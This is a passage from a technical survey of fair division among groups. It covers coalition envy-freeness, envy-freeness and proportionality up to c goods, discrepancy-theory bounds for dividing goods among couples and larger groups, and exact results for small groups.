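In the hall, if everyone has 3.5 tokens, the equilibrium price is one token per slot. Mia buys 3.5 mornings, Otto buys 3.5 evenings, and Pia and Rolf each buy 3.5 of the remaining slots. At the same prices, the bundles in the table cost 3, 3, 4 and 4 tokens. This inequality shows up when we compare one pair of members with another pair, but not when we compare individual members.

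The definition extends to sets of different sizes. If S has two members and T has six, S can claim only a third of what T holds. These rescaled goods cost exactly two agents' budgets, so the proof still works. Taking S to be a single agent and T to be all n agents gives proportionality, since no agent may prefer 1/n of all the goods to their own bundle.

Coalition envy-freeness is very restrictive when there are many agents. According to Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules*, Varian showed that in an economy with a continuum of agents, the coalition envy-free and efficient allocations are exactly the equal-budget equilibria. Zhou (1992) got the same equivalence with a different criterion, that no agent prefers the average bundle of any set of other agents to their own. *Fairness and Formation Rules of Coalitions* (Donnini and Pesce, 2021) examines which sets this comparison must include. In a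 continuum economy, considering only arbitrarily small sets is enough, but if only sets above some minimum size count, the criterion can admit allocations that are not equal-budget equilibria.

### Land and time

Coalition envy-free divisions also exist for cakes when each agent has an additive value measure, single points are worth nothing, and a larger piece is always better than a smaller one inside it. Berliant, Thomson and Dunz (1992) proved this in *On the fair division of a heterogeneous commodity*. The shares may consist of many separate parts. They also showed that without additivity, if preferences are only continuous and monotonic, there may be no division that is both envy-free and efficient, and hence none that is coalition envy-free.

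Husseinov (2011), in *A theory of a heterogeneous divisible commodity exchange economy*, replaces additive values with convex preferences over land but keeps prices additive, so a plot costs the sum of the prices of its parts. He proves that a competitive equilibrium exists in this setting. According to Aziz and Rey (2019), in *Almost Group Envy-free Allocation of Indivisible Goods and Chores*, his fairness result concerns a weaker form of coalition envy-freeness, in which S envies T only if every member of S would strictly gain. The cost argument is simpler for this form because a strictly better bundle always costs more than the budget, and the proof can skip the step about leftover tokens.

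When each person must receive a single interval, as when people take turns using a facility, Berliant and colleagues proved the stronger result that every envy-free division is efficient and coalition envy-free among divisions of this kind. Suppose everyone likes a new division at least as much as an old, envy-free one. The person with the first new interval must value it at least as much as her old share, which she valued at least as much as the first old interval. The first new interval therefore cannot be a strict part of the first old one, so the first cut has not moved left. The second new interval then starts no earlier than the second old one, so by the same reasoning the second cut has not moved left either, and the same holds for each later cut.

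But the last new interval then lies inside the last old one, so the two must be equal, and the last cut has not moved. Working backwards in the same way, we find that no cut has moved. The new division contains the same intervals as the old one, perhaps with different owners, and nobody can gain because nobody preferred another person's interval. If S takes over T's intervals, the same argument applies to each unbroken stretch. A stretch made of three old intervals has room for at most three acceptable new ones, so when S and T are the same size, S must divide the stretches exactly as T did.

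This result holds only if everyone values every part of the cake. Suppose the cake is a ten-hour day, Mia wants only the first hour, and Otto values all ten hours equally. If Mia has the first three hours and Otto the other seven, neither envies the other, but Otto could have two of Mia's hours without making her worse off.

### Splitting a group's share among its members

In an intermediate case, a fixed group receives a bundle and then splits it into private shares. A village might divide land into family plots, or a charity might distribute food to the people it serves. If there are n people across all the groups, the natural requirement is that each person gets a share worth at least 1/n of the whole to them.

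If group j has n_j of the n agents and each member values the group's bundle at n_j/n or more, the group can divide the bundle among its members with the Banach–Knaster procedure. Each member then gets at least 1/n_j of the bundle's value, and so at least 1/n of the total. The condition on the bundles is unanimous proportionality with entitlements based on group size, so a division that satisfies it always exists.

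The example of the choir and the painter shows how this differs from the shared-bundle model, where each group's benchmark is 1/k. Ana and Bela value all the mornings at 0.8 and all the evenings at 0.2, and Carl and Dora value them at 0.3 and 0.7. If the choir sings together, giving it half of the mornings and half of the evenings is fair to everyone, since each person values their group's bundle at 1/2. If the three singers instead practise alone, one to a slot, each of the four people has a benchmark of 1/4. With the same half of the hall, the choir can give its worst-off member at most about 0.22, by giving Carl about 2.2 of its 3.5 evenings and dividing all its other slots between Ana and Bela. Dora still has 0.5, twice her benchmark.

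If the four people instead have equal budgets, Ana and Bela buy three and a half mornings each, and Carl and Dora buy three and a half evenings each. Ana and Bela each value their shares at 0.4, and Carl and Dora each value theirs at 0.35. The choir as a whole has all the mornings and half the evenings.

Disagreement within a group can also make the group harder to satisfy when its members share a bundle, but easier to satisfy when they keep separate shares. In the shared hall, Carl's tastes left Dora with two fewer evenings because the choir's bundle had to suit all its members. With private shares, the choir can bring all three singers up to 1/4 by splitting about 4.4 mornings between Ana and Bela and giving Carl 2.5 evenings. Ana values this whole bundle at 0.57 and Carl values it at 0.44. If all three had the same tastes, they would need a bundle that each of them valued at 0.75. A group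 can therefore sometimes bring every member up to 1/n even if they all value its bundle at less than n_j/n.

Even when members keep separate shares, there may be no fair division that gives each group a connected piece. Suppose two teams are dividing a day at a basketball court, and each team has one player who wants only the start of the day and one who wants only the end. No single cut works for all four players, whether teammates practise together or alone.

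The shared-bundle model fits goods that one member can use without leaving less for the others, such as a park or a joint rehearsal. With money, food or individual practice time, each person needs their own share, so group size matters. Coalition envy-freeness is most useful when the relevant groups overlap or nobody knows them in advance. If the groups are fixed and receive their goods first, a two-stage model, in which members then divide their group's goods, describes the problem better.

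### Whole goods

Whole goods again require a weaker criterion. An allocation is envy-free up to one good, or EF1, if, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. Conitzer and colleagues show that an EF1 allocation can still leave a set of people far behind. Suppose the hall has two mornings and two evenings to assign. Mia wants only mornings, Otto and a friend want only evenings, and Pia and Rolf like both equally. Giving Pia and Rolf one morning and one evening each satisfies EF1. But Mia and Otto then get nothing, although the same four slots could give each of them two useful ones.

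Removing one good in total is not enough to make a relaxed version of coalition envy-freeness achievable. If 100 identical people divide 150 identical goods, the fairest outcome gives two goods to 50 people and one good to each of the others. The second set envies the first until 50 goods are gone, one for each member. Conitzer and colleagues therefore remove one good per person, in one of two ways:

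- **Before.** Each member of T loses one good before S divides what is left.
- **After.** S divides all of T's goods, and each member of S then gives up one good from their new bundle.

Both versions also cover sets of different sizes by using a scaling factor. The "after" version excludes divisions that give some member of S nothing of value. The "before" version excludes a pair of sets only if no division of all of T's goods would give every member of S something of value. Neither version implies the other in general.

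An allocation satisfying both always exists. Conitzer and colleagues prove this for any allocation in which nobody holds a good that is worthless to them and moving a single good from one agent to another never raises the product of the two agents' values. This is a local version of the product rule that gives equal-budget equilibria for divisible goods, and the proof again uses prices. If agent j holds good g, let its price be p(g) = V_j(g)/V_j(X_j), so that every nonempty bundle costs exactly 1. Since moving g to agent i doesn't raise the product,

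V_i(g) ≤ p(g)·(V_i(X_i) + V_i(g)).

Consider the "after" version with two sets of s agents. Let h_i be the good that agent i in S values most in the new bundle Y_i. Adding up the inequality over the goods in Y_i gives

V_i(Y_i) ≤ p(Y_i)·(V_i(X_i) + V_i(h_i)).

If S still envied T after each member gave up h_i, every V_i(Y_i) would be at least V_i(X_i) + V_i(h_i), and at least one would be strictly larger. Every Y_i would then cost at least 1, and at least one would cost more, so together they would cost more than s. This is impossible because T's goods cost at most s.

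One can find such an allocation by starting from any allocation and moving one good at a time as long as a move raises the product. Conitzer and colleagues tried this on 2,754 problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. It took six moves on average and never more than 91, and the result was Pareto efficient in over 88% of cases. They also proved that checking whether a given allocation meets either standard is coNP-hard, so an efficient general method for checking is unlikely to exist.

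Aziz and Rey extend the "after" version to chores, comparing only sets of equal size. They give an efficient algorithm that always finds an allocation satisfying this version when all agents have identical values, even if some items are goods and others are chores. But they show that for monotonic values that need not be additive, such an allocation may not exist even when all the items are goods.

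### Averages and fixed groups

*Group Envy Freeness and Group Pareto Efficiency in Fair Division* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2020) compares sets of agents by average value instead. An allocation is (a, b)-group envy-free if, for every set G of a agents and every set H of b agents, the average value that G's members place on their own bundles is at least the average value they place on the bundles of H's members. With n agents in total, (1, 1) is ordinary envy-freeness and (1, n) is proportionality. Increasing either number gives a weaker condition. Suppose three agents divide three goods, and each good is worth 1 to one agent, 1.5 to another and 2 to the third. Each agent values the three goods at 1, 1.5 and 2 in some order, and holds the one they value at 1.5. Everyone envies somebody, so (1, 1) fails, but (1, 3) and (3, 1) both hold.

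Envy-freeness implies all of these conditions, because each follows from averaging comparisons between individuals. The first allocation of the hall satisfies them all, although Mia and Otto together envy Pia and Rolf. Unlike coalition envy-freeness, the definition adds up different people's values. But it is easier to apply, since it requires only each agent's value for the bundles people actually hold, not for every way of redividing them. Even the weaker conditions can't always be met. If everyone values a single indivisible good equally, every condition except (n, n) fails, whoever gets the good.

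Aleksandrov and Walsh treat efficiency in the same way. An allocation is *a*-group Pareto efficient if no other allocation is at least as good on average for every set of *a* agents and better for at least one such set. This is ordinary Pareto efficiency for *a* = 1, and for *a* = *n* it requires the largest possible total value. Suppose one agent values two goods at 1 and 2, and another values them at 2 and 1. Giving both goods to one agent is Pareto efficient but not 2-group Pareto efficient, because the total value is 3 and giving each agent their favourite would raise it to 4.

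Conitzer and colleagues asked whether removing one good per group, instead of one per person, could be enough if the groups are fixed in advance. Scarlett, Teh and Zick (2023) study this question in *For One and All* for groups weighted by size. They require EF1 between individuals and also between groups, where removing one good from the envied group's combined goods must end any envy, measured per member. EF1 between individuals doesn't guarantee EF1 between groups. If five identical goods go to a group of one and a group of two, giving one good to the single person and two to each of the others satisfies EF1 between individuals. But the pair then has two goods per member, and would still have 1.5 after losing one, which is more than the single person's one. Giving two goods to the single person, two to one member of the pair and one to the other satisfies both conditions.

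Scarlett and colleagues prove that both conditions can always hold together if the members of each group have the same values, even if values differ between groups. When all agents have identical values, they can strengthen the individual condition so that removing any good, even the least valuable, ends the envy. Their algorithm adds the goods, from most to least valuable, to whichever of n bundles is currently worth least. The groups then take turns receiving bundles at a rate that depends on their size. The group condition cannot always be strengthened in the same way. If two pairs divide one very valuable good and three ordinary ones, EF1 requires everyone to get one good, and the pair without the valuable good still envies the other pair after the other pair's ordinary good is removed. When values differ within groups, Scarlett and colleagues still guarantee EF1 between individuals,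 but only a one-third approximation to an adapted version of the group condition.

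## Whole goods: how close to fair an allocation can always be

When the members of each group share a bundle of whole goods, an exactly fair allocation may not exist, even in small problems. In the village hall, giving the choir (Ana, Bela and Carl) every morning and two of the seven evenings was fair to everyone and split no slot. Now suppose the hall closes on Sunday evenings. Carl and Dora each value a morning at 3 points and an evening at 7, so the remaining seven mornings and six evenings are worth 63 points to each of them. Because they have the same tastes but belong to different groups, a fair allocation must give each of them exactly 31.5 points. Every slot is worth a whole number of points, so no allocation is fair to both.

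The unfairness is slight here. If the choir takes the seven mornings and two evenings, Carl has 35 points and Dora has 28, which is one evening less. But the unfairness can be large if everybody values one good, such as a family house, at nearly the whole total. Every member of a group without it then gets almost nothing, however many smaller goods the group receives. No fixed share of the value can be guaranteed, so researchers measure unfairness by counting goods instead.

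### Fairness up to c goods

An allocation is envy-free up to c goods, or EFc, if for every member i of every group j, and every other group l, there is a set B of at most c goods in X_l such that

V_i(X_j) ≥ V_i(X_l without B).

It is proportional up to c goods, or PROPc, if for every member i of every group j there is a set B of at most c goods outside X_j such that

V_i(X_j) + V_i(B) ≥ 1/k.

Each member may choose a different set B. In the hall example, Dora stops envying the choir if she ignores one of its evenings, so the allocation satisfies EF1. One more evening would bring her to 35 points, so it also satisfies PROP1.

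Every EFc allocation is also PROPc. Let B be the c goods that member i values most among those outside her bundle. By EFc, her own bundle is worth at least V_i(X_l) − V_i(B) to her for every group l. Averaging over all k groups shows that it is worth at least 1/k − V_i(B), as PROPc requires. The converse fails for three or more groups. If three groups receive 100, 200 and 0 of 300 equal goods, a member of the first group has exactly a third of the total value, but she stops envying the second group only if 100 of its goods are ignored.

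Single agents can always reach an EF1 allocation by taking turns picking their favourite remaining good. If an agent ignores the first good that another agent picked, each of her own picks came before the other's next one, so she values it at least as much and doesn't envy what is left. Groups can't use this method, because their members may disagree about which good to pick.

EF1 can be impossible even when two groups of three people divide three paintings. Suppose each member of a group wants a different pair of paintings. One group gets at least two paintings, and the other group has a member who wants exactly those two. She gets nothing she wants, and she still envies the other group if one painting is ignored. Similarly, EFc is impossible with 2c + 1 goods if each group contains a member for every possible set of c + 1 goods. This needs at least 3 members per group for c = 1, 10 for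 c = 2 and 35 for c = 3. The required size roughly quadruples with each step, so the smallest c that can always be guaranteed grows at least in proportion to log n. Maria Kyropoulou, Warut Suksompong and Alexandros Voudouris proved a lower bound of this order in 2020, when the best upper bound for two groups was n − 1.

### Rounding the equal split

An allocation of whole goods is a rounding of the equal split. In each good's column of the table of shares, one entry rises from 1/k to 1 and the others fall to 0. The allocation's fairness depends on how far this rounding moves each agent's value for each bundle from 1/k of her total. Rescaling each agent's values so that her favourite good is worth 1 makes this change easier to measure.

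Discrepancy theory studies how small the largest of these errors can be. In its basic form, the task is to colour the elements of n sets with k colours so that every set contains nearly equal numbers of each colour. *A new lower bound for multi-color discrepancy with applications to fair division* (Caragiannis, Larsen and Shyam, 2025) translates this into fair division by treating elements as goods, colours as bundles, and each set as an agent who values the goods in it at 1 and all others at 0. The discrepancy of a colouring is the largest difference, over all sets and colours, between the number of elements of that colour in the set and 1/k of the set's size. The discrepancy of the collection of sets is the smallest discrepancy of any colouring.

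Suppose there are four goods, two colours and the sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. To divide the three pairs evenly, goods 2, 3 and 4 must all have the opposite colour to good 1. But then three of the four goods in the largest set have the same colour, one more than half. Every colouring is off by at least one good for some set, so the discrepancy is 1.

### Leaving only n goods to round

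With thousands of goods and a few agents, the errors don't accumulate, because most of the goods can each go whole to one group without changing any agent's value. József Beck and Tibor Fiala used the following step in 1981.

Suppose there are two groups, and let x_g be the fraction of good g that goes to the first group, starting at 1/2 for every good. Changing these fractions by amounts y_g leaves agent i's value for both bundles unchanged if

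V_i(1)·y_1 + V_i(2)·y_2 + … + V_i(m)·y_m = 0.

This gives one equation for each agent. As long as more than n goods are split, there are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero solution changes only split goods. We can move the fractions in that direction until one of them reaches 0 or 1, fix that good, and repeat until at most n goods are still split.

For example, suppose one agent values three goods at 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and another values them at 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The changes (1, 1, −3) solve both equations. Starting from halves, we can add a sixth to each of the first two fractions and take a half from the third to get 2/3, 2/3 and 0. The third good now belongs wholly to the second group, and each agent still values both bundles at 1.

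Segal-Halevi and Suksompong's bound of n − 1 for two groups follows from applying this step to n − 1 of the agents and then giving any good that is still split to the group with the larger part of it. Suppose one of these n − 1 agents ignores the goods that the other group gained in this rounding. Compared with the fractional allocation, the other group loses the larger part of each ignored good, and her own group loses only the smaller part. Her own group received all the other split goods. She valued the two fractional bundles equally, so she no longer envies the other group, and she has ignored at most n − 1 goods. The last agent then chooses the bundle she prefers for her group.

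### From n to the square root of n

Random rounding does better, giving each remaining good independently to the first group with probability x_g. Each agent's average value does not change, and the errors from different goods partly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given agent's error exceeds t is at most 2e^(−2t²/n). If t is slightly above √(n·ln(2n)/2), these probabilities sum to less than 1 over all n agents, so some outcome keeps every agent's error to at most t. For 100 agents, t is about 16, while rounding each good to the nearer group could produce an error of 50.

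The logarithm appears because the bound must hold even for the unluckiest of n agents. Joel Spencer removed it in 1985 in *Six standard deviations suffice*. The proofs rely on colouring a constant fraction of the goods at a time (Dupre la Tour and Fujii, 2025, *Discrepancy And Fair Division For Non-Additive Valuations*). If M goods are left, one can round half of them with an error of order √(M·log(2n/M)) for every agent. The next batch is half as large, so its error is smaller by a factor of nearly √2. The errors of all the batches add up to a constant times √n.

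In 2003, Benjamin Doerr and Anand Srivastav extended the bound to any number of colours k by halving repeatedly. With eight bundles, one first divides the goods into two lots, each meant for four bundles. If each halving has an error of E, the first adds E/4 to each bundle because four bundles share the error, the second adds E/2 and the last adds E, so the total is below 2E. More colours would add only smaller terms, so the bound doesn't depend on k. If k is not a power of two, some splits use fractions such as 2/5 instead of 1/2.

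A small error in value doesn't guarantee a small c, because an agent may value every good in some bundle so little that removing a few of them doesn't make up for the error. Manurangsi and Suksompong solved this by balancing two things for each agent. Let T be a whole number at least as large as the discrepancy for 2n sets and k colours, and call the 3Tk goods that an agent values most her large goods and the rest her small goods. Each bundle must contain 1/k of her large goods to within T, so between 2T and 4T of them. Each bundle must also contain 1/k of the value of her small goods to within T·p, where p is her value for the least valuable of her large goods.

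Another group's bundle contains at most 4T large goods. If she ignores them, the small goods that remain are worth at most 2T·p more to her than the small goods in her own bundle. The large goods in her own bundle are worth at least 2T·p to her, so she doesn't envy the other group. If there are fewer than 3Tk goods in all, every good is large, and ignoring at most 4T of them empties the other bundle.

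The allocation is therefore EF(4T) for everyone, and T is of order √n. The bound holds for any number of goods and groups and any assignment of agents to groups. Manurangsi and Suksompong also note that a polynomial-time algorithm finds such an allocation. Improving on this guarantee is hard even when an exact division exists. For any fixed number of groups with n' members each, they prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish problems that have an exact division into whole goods from problems in which every allocation violates PROPc for some c of order √n'.

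### Lower bounds for envy

Manurangsi and Suksompong proved that c must sometimes be of order √(n_1/k³), where n_1 is the size of the largest group. This lower bound matches the upper bound of order √n when the number of groups k is fixed, but it falls quickly as k grows.

Caragiannis and colleagues raised the lower bound to order √(n/(k·ln k)) with random sets. They put each element into each set with probability 1/2. For any particular colouring, the number of elements of one colour in a random set fluctuates by about the square root of the number of elements of that colour. The chance that all n sets are balanced is therefore so small that its sum over all k^m possible colourings of m elements is below 1, which means that some collection of sets has no balanced colouring. They adapted the same argument to groups.

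*Tight Lower Bound for Multicolor Discrepancy* (Manurangsi and Meka, 2026) replaced the random sets with an explicit construction. It uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows are orthogonal. Each row becomes the set of elements it marks with a plus. With four rows, the sets are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Errors on individual elements can't cancel in every set at once. With t sets, the sum of the squared errors of the sets is at least t/4 times the sum of the squared errors of all but one of the elements.

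With two colours, every element contributes an error of 1/2, because it goes wholly to one side. With 50 colours, the same collection would be much easier to balance for a single colour, whose fair share of each element is only 1/50 and which could receive none. Manurangsi and Meka therefore make about k/2 copies of each element. A colour's fair share of each element is then between 1/4 and 1/2 of a copy, and since it must get a whole number of copies, it is off by at least 1/4 for every element. So whatever goods one selects, the number selected from some set differs from 1/k of that set's size by at least √(t − 1)/16. This lower bound on discrepancy is of order √n for every k, so it matches Doerr and Srivastav's upper bound.

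For groups, the result gave a lower bound of order √n_1. Manurangsi and Meka put pairs of people with opposite tastes into the largest group and one person who values all goods equally into each of the others. This bound is weak when all groups are small. For couples, it was a constant, while the upper bound was still of order √n. Since single agents can always have EF1, Manurangsi and Meka thought the upper bound was the one to improve.

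### Couples with opposite tastes

In January 2026 Dupré la Tour proved the opposite, that c may have to be of order √n even if every group is a couple. The construction has k couples and m goods, with a set S_i of the goods for each couple i. The husband values each good in S_i at 1 and all others at 0, and the wife values each good in S_i at 0 and all others at 1.

Suppose an allocation is EFc. Since values are 0 or 1, any other bundle contains at most c more goods that the husband wants than the couple's own bundle does, and the same is true for the wife. Together they want everything, so any other bundle has at most 2c more goods than theirs. This holds for every couple, so any two bundles differ in size by at most 2c, and each contains between m/k − 2c and m/k + 2c goods.

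No bundle contains more than c more goods from S_i than the couple's own bundle does, so the couple's bundle contains at least the average less c, or |S_i|/k − c, where |S_i| is the number of goods in S_i. By the same argument, it contains at least (m − |S_i|)/k − c of the goods that the wife wants. It has at most m/k + 2c goods in all. Subtracting the wife's minimum from this total leaves at most |S_i|/k + 3c goods that the husband wants, and subtracting his minimum leaves at most (m − |S_i|)/k + 3c that she wants.

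Any other bundle can exceed these limits by at most c, so it contains at most |S_i|/k + 4c goods that the husband wants and at most (m − |S_i|)/k + 4c that the wife wants. Since it has at least m/k − 2c goods in all, it contains at least |S_i|/k − 6c that the husband wants. So every bundle contains |S_i|/k goods from S_i, to within 6c.

The same is true for every couple's set, so one bundle must contain 1/k of each of the k sets, to within 6c. If the sets are those of Manurangsi and Meka, every selection of goods contains more or less than 1/k of some set, by at least √(k − 1)/16. Therefore c ≥ √(k − 1)/96, where k is half the number of people.

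For other group sizes, Dupré la Tour pairs up as many members of each group as possible and lets any leftover member value all goods equally. There are at least (n − k)/2 pairs, which gives

c ≥ (1/96)·√((n − k)/2 − 1)

whenever n is at least k + 4. The number n − k counts the people beyond one per group. If it is a fixed fraction of n, as it is for couples, the lower bound is of order √n and matches the upper bound.

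### When most groups are single people

The general upper bound is too high only when nearly every agent is in a group of one. Dupré la Tour proved that if k is a prime power, some allocation is EFc with c of order √((n − k)·log k), or of order n − k if that is smaller. In that case, the two bounds differ by at most a factor of order √(log k).

The proof uses the theorem of Jojić, Panina and Živaljević in the same way as for envy-free cake divisions, with one chooser in each group. In the resulting fractional allocation, the choosers envy nobody and the other n − k people value all bundles equally. Each bundle consists of at most n − k + 1 intervals, so it contains parts of at most 2(n − k + 1) split goods. Rounding the split goods in any way produces an error of order n − k, and rounding them at random gives the bound with the logarithm. The choosers first take turns picking a few favourite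 goods, which gives each of them a reserve to cover these errors and allows the errors to be expressed as numbers of goods.

Suppose three couples and 94 single people divide some goods. They form 97 groups, a prime number, and n − k = 100 − 97 = 3. The guarantee is a constant, and it would stay the same if thousands of single people joined, as long as the number of groups was still a prime power. For other numbers of groups, the proof adds dummy groups to reach the next prime power, then redivides the goods those groups receive, which multiplies the bound by a factor of order log m/log k. The proof is not constructive, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find these allocations.

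### Why proportionality is easier

As with cakes, proportionality doesn't require agents to agree on how the other groups divide the rest. Manurangsi and Meka used this to lower the upper bound for PROPc from order √n to order √n_1. In the repeated halving, a lot meant for k' groups concerns at most k'·n_1 people. Dividing the lot produces an error of order √(k'·n_1), spread over about k'/2 bundles, so the error per bundle is of order √(n_1/k'). These errors shrink quickly as k' grows, and they sum to order √n_1. For couples this is a constant, so PROPc holds with a fixed c however many couples there are, while the c required for EFc grows with their number.

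A further advantage is that nobody objects to getting too much. Shekhovtsov, Sokolov and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Proportional Group Fair Divisions and One-Sided Discrepancy*, exploited it in September 2026. They proved that the smallest c for which a PROPc allocation always exists is at least of order √(n/k) and at most of order

√((n/k)·(ln^(3/2)(n_1·k/n) + 1)).

Here n/k is the average group size and n_1·k/n is the ratio of the largest group size to the average. When all groups have the same size, the logarithm is 0 and the bounds agree up to a constant.

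A large group among small ones is difficult to handle because rounding errors tend to be larger for members of large groups. Shekhovtsov and colleagues compensate these members in advance with gifts. For each group in turn, the procedure repeatedly gives the group the good with the highest total value to its members who still need compensation. A member drops out once her gifts cover the error she can expect, and the gifts to the group stop when no remaining good has much total value to the members still left. The remaining goods are then easier to round, because the error depends on how much the members value each good in total.

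An agent loses at most 1/k of a good with each gift to another group, since that is the share of it she could have expected. Up to logarithms, the number of gifts is of order √(nk), so each agent loses at most on the order of √(n/k) goods in total. Under a two-sided requirement, which also forbids a bundle from being worth too much, the gifts themselves would count as errors.

The proof of the lower bound divides each large group into subgroups of about n/(2k) people and gives each subgroup its own stretch of goods. Within a subgroup, people have opposite tastes based on Manurangsi and Meka's sets. They are all satisfied only if their group gets on the order of √(n/k) more goods than 1/k of the stretch. There are about k subgroups in total, so the large groups need on the order of √(nk) goods beyond their share. Those goods are then unavailable to the small groups, whose members value all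 goods equally.

### Values that are not additive

These arguments add up values good by good, so they don't apply when goods complement each other, as a left and a right glove do, or replace each other. For two groups, *Discrepancy Beyond Additive Functions with Applications to Fair Division* (Hollender, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2025) proves that some allocation is EFc with c of order √(n·log n), assuming only that values are monotone, meaning that an extra good never makes a bundle worse. The best previous bound was of order n.

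The value of a fractional bundle can be defined as its expected value when each good is included at random, with probability equal to its fraction. Without additivity, the linear-algebra step no longer works, but the Borsuk–Ulam theorem still gives two fractional bundles that every agent values equally, with at most n split goods. Rounding these goods at random then produces an error of order √(n·log n). Colouring in batches removes the logarithm for additive values, but not here, because two batches that are each nearly balanced may be badly unbalanced together.

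To bound the number of goods, Hollender and colleagues apply this result to a different quantity, roughly how many goods an agent would have to add to a bundle before she liked it as much as the rest. Adding or removing one good changes this number by at most 1. The number is 0 for at least one of the two bundles, so if the two numbers are nearly equal, both are small. Dupre la Tour and Fujii independently got a bound of the same order without assuming monotone values, but they count goods moved from one bundle to the other, which is a weaker standard than ignoring goods.

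With three or more groups, one bundle doesn't determine the others, so this number has no obvious counterpart. Dupre la Tour and Fujii still bound the differences in value by order √(n·log(nk)) when k is a prime power and one good changes an agent's value by at most 1. Whether this extends to a bound on c is open.

### One hundred people

The table applies the formulas to 100 people, either in two groups of 50 or in 50 couples, with all constants left out:

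| Bound on c | Formula | Two groups of 50 | 50 couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFc, always enough | √n | 10 | 10 |
| EFc, sometimes necessary (Manurangsi and Suksompong) | √(n_1/k³) | 2.5 | 0.004 |
| EFc, sometimes necessary (Caragiannis and colleagues) | √(n/(k·ln k)) | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| EFc, sometimes necessary (Manurangsi and Meka) | √n_1 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| EFc, sometimes necessary (Dupré la Tour) | √(n − k) | 9.9 | 7.1 |
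| PROPc, enough and sometimes necessary | √(n/k) | 7.1 | 1.4 |

With two groups, all the formulas are of order √n and differ only by constants, so the differences in that column are not meaningful. With 50 couples, only Dupré la Tour's bound is close to the upper bound. If the 100 people form one group of 51 and 49 groups of one, the formulas for PROPc give a lower bound of 1.4 and an upper bound of 3.7, compared with 7.1 from Manurangsi and Meka's √n_1.

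None of these numbers is a guarantee, because the proven constants are far from tight. For two groups of 50, the example with seven goods and 35 members per group rules out EF3, while the bound of Hollender and colleagues, which has an explicit constant, guarantees EF70. The smallest c for which an EFc allocation always exists for these 100 people is therefore between 4 and 70. The theorem of Caragiannis and colleagues on colourings, as stated, covers only cases with more than 4 × 10²¹ colours. Dupré la Tour's formula, with its proven constant, gives only c ≥ 0.05 for 50 couples and doesn't rule out EF1 until there are more than 18,434 couples. Gölz and Yaghoubizade found that EF1 can fail with three.

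## Whole goods: small groups, random values, majorities and money

Bounds of order √n with loose constants don't help two couples dividing the contents of a house. For groups this small, one can often determine exactly whether ignoring a single good is enough to guarantee fairness. Fair allocations are easier to find when people's values are random, when only part of each group must be satisfied, or when the groups can use money.

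### Four people or fewer

Single agents can always have an EF1 allocation, even if their values are not additive. In 2004 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis, Elchanan Mossel and Amin Saberi published a method that needs only monotone values. It gives out the goods one at a time, always to an agent whom nobody envies, so any envy this creates disappears if her newest good is ignored. If everybody is envied, some agents envy one another in a circle, and each of them takes the bundle she envies. This repeats until there is an agent whom nobody envies. The method fails for couples, because an exchange that one partner welcomes may leave the other worse off.

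*Almost Envy-Freeness in Group Resource Allocation* (Kyropoulou, Suksompong and Voudouris, 2019) uses a form of cut-and-choose to divide goods between a couple and a single person. The method takes any two of the three people and ranks the goods separately by each one's values. If the number of goods is odd, it first adds a worthless one. In each ranking, it links the best good to the second best, the third to the fourth, and so on. Any closed chain of links alternates between the two rankings, so it has an even number of links. The goods can therefore be split into two bundles so that every link joins goods in different bundles.

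Each bundle then contains one good from every linked pair. As when agents take turns picking, the first person values her best good in either bundle at least as much as her second best in the other, and so on down her ranking, so either bundle is EF1 for her. The same holds for the second person, and the third person picks the bundle she prefers for her group.

This method does not extend to two couples, because there may be no division in which three people would each accept either bundle. If there are three goods and each of the three people wants a different pair, any division puts both goods in someone's pair in the same bundle.

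Gölz and Yaghoubizade proved that two couples can nevertheless always have an EF1 allocation. They rank the goods by one person's values, say Anna's, and pair them as before. Any allocation that gives each couple one good from every pair is EF1 for her. They then use a linear programme to choose what fraction of each good goes to each couple, maximising the smallest margin by which any of the other three people prefers their own couple's bundle. Splitting every good in half gives a margin of 0, so the maximum is at least 0. Counting the constraints that hold with equality at a corner of the feasible region shows that some optimal solution splits at most two pairs of goods.

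There are then four ways to round the two pairs. If the split goods are already close to whole, each couple can take the goods of which it has the larger part. Otherwise, each of the three people accepts at least two of the four roundings, and any two people accept at least one rounding in common. If one of the three accepts all four, a rounding that the other two both accept suits all three. If nobody does, the couples swap all their other goods. After the swap, each person rejects at most one of the four roundings, so at least one rounding suits all three.

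The argument doesn't depend on who belongs to which group, so it also covers a group of three and a group of one. According to Gölz and Yaghoubizade, Xiaolin Bu and colleagues independently proved the result for two couples with any monotone values.

### Three couples and five goods

With three couples, EF1 can fail. Gölz and Yaghoubizade give this example:

| Value to | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 |
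|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First husband | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First wife | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second husband | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second wife | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third husband | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third wife | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Everyone wants three of the five goods. If a person gets none of them, one of the other two bundles holds at least two, and she still envies its owners after ignoring one good. Everyone therefore needs at least one good that they want. There are only five goods for three couples, so one couple gets at most one. That couple must get good 5, the only good both spouses want. The other two couples divide the first four goods, and each needs two of them, because no husband and wife want the same good among those four.

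Four goods can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and each way matches the tastes of one couple, with the husband's two favourites in one pair and the wife's in the other. If the matching couple gets one of the pairs, one spouse gets nothing they want. If it gets good 5, each spouse values their own bundle at 1 and another couple's bundle at 4, or 2 after one good is removed. EF1 fails in both cases. Gölz and Yaghoubizade extend the example to any larger number of couples.

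### Wanting a good or not

The exact limits for two groups are known when each person either wants a good or doesn't and counts the wanted goods in the bundle. Kyropoulou and colleagues proved that under such yes/no valuations, an EF1 allocation always exists if one group has one member and the other at most five, or if one group has two members and the other at most three. It can fail for all larger groups, as three examples show:

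| Group sizes | Goods | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 4 | each wants a different pair | wants all four |
| 4 and 2 | 4 | want 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4 | want 1 and 2, 3 and 4 |
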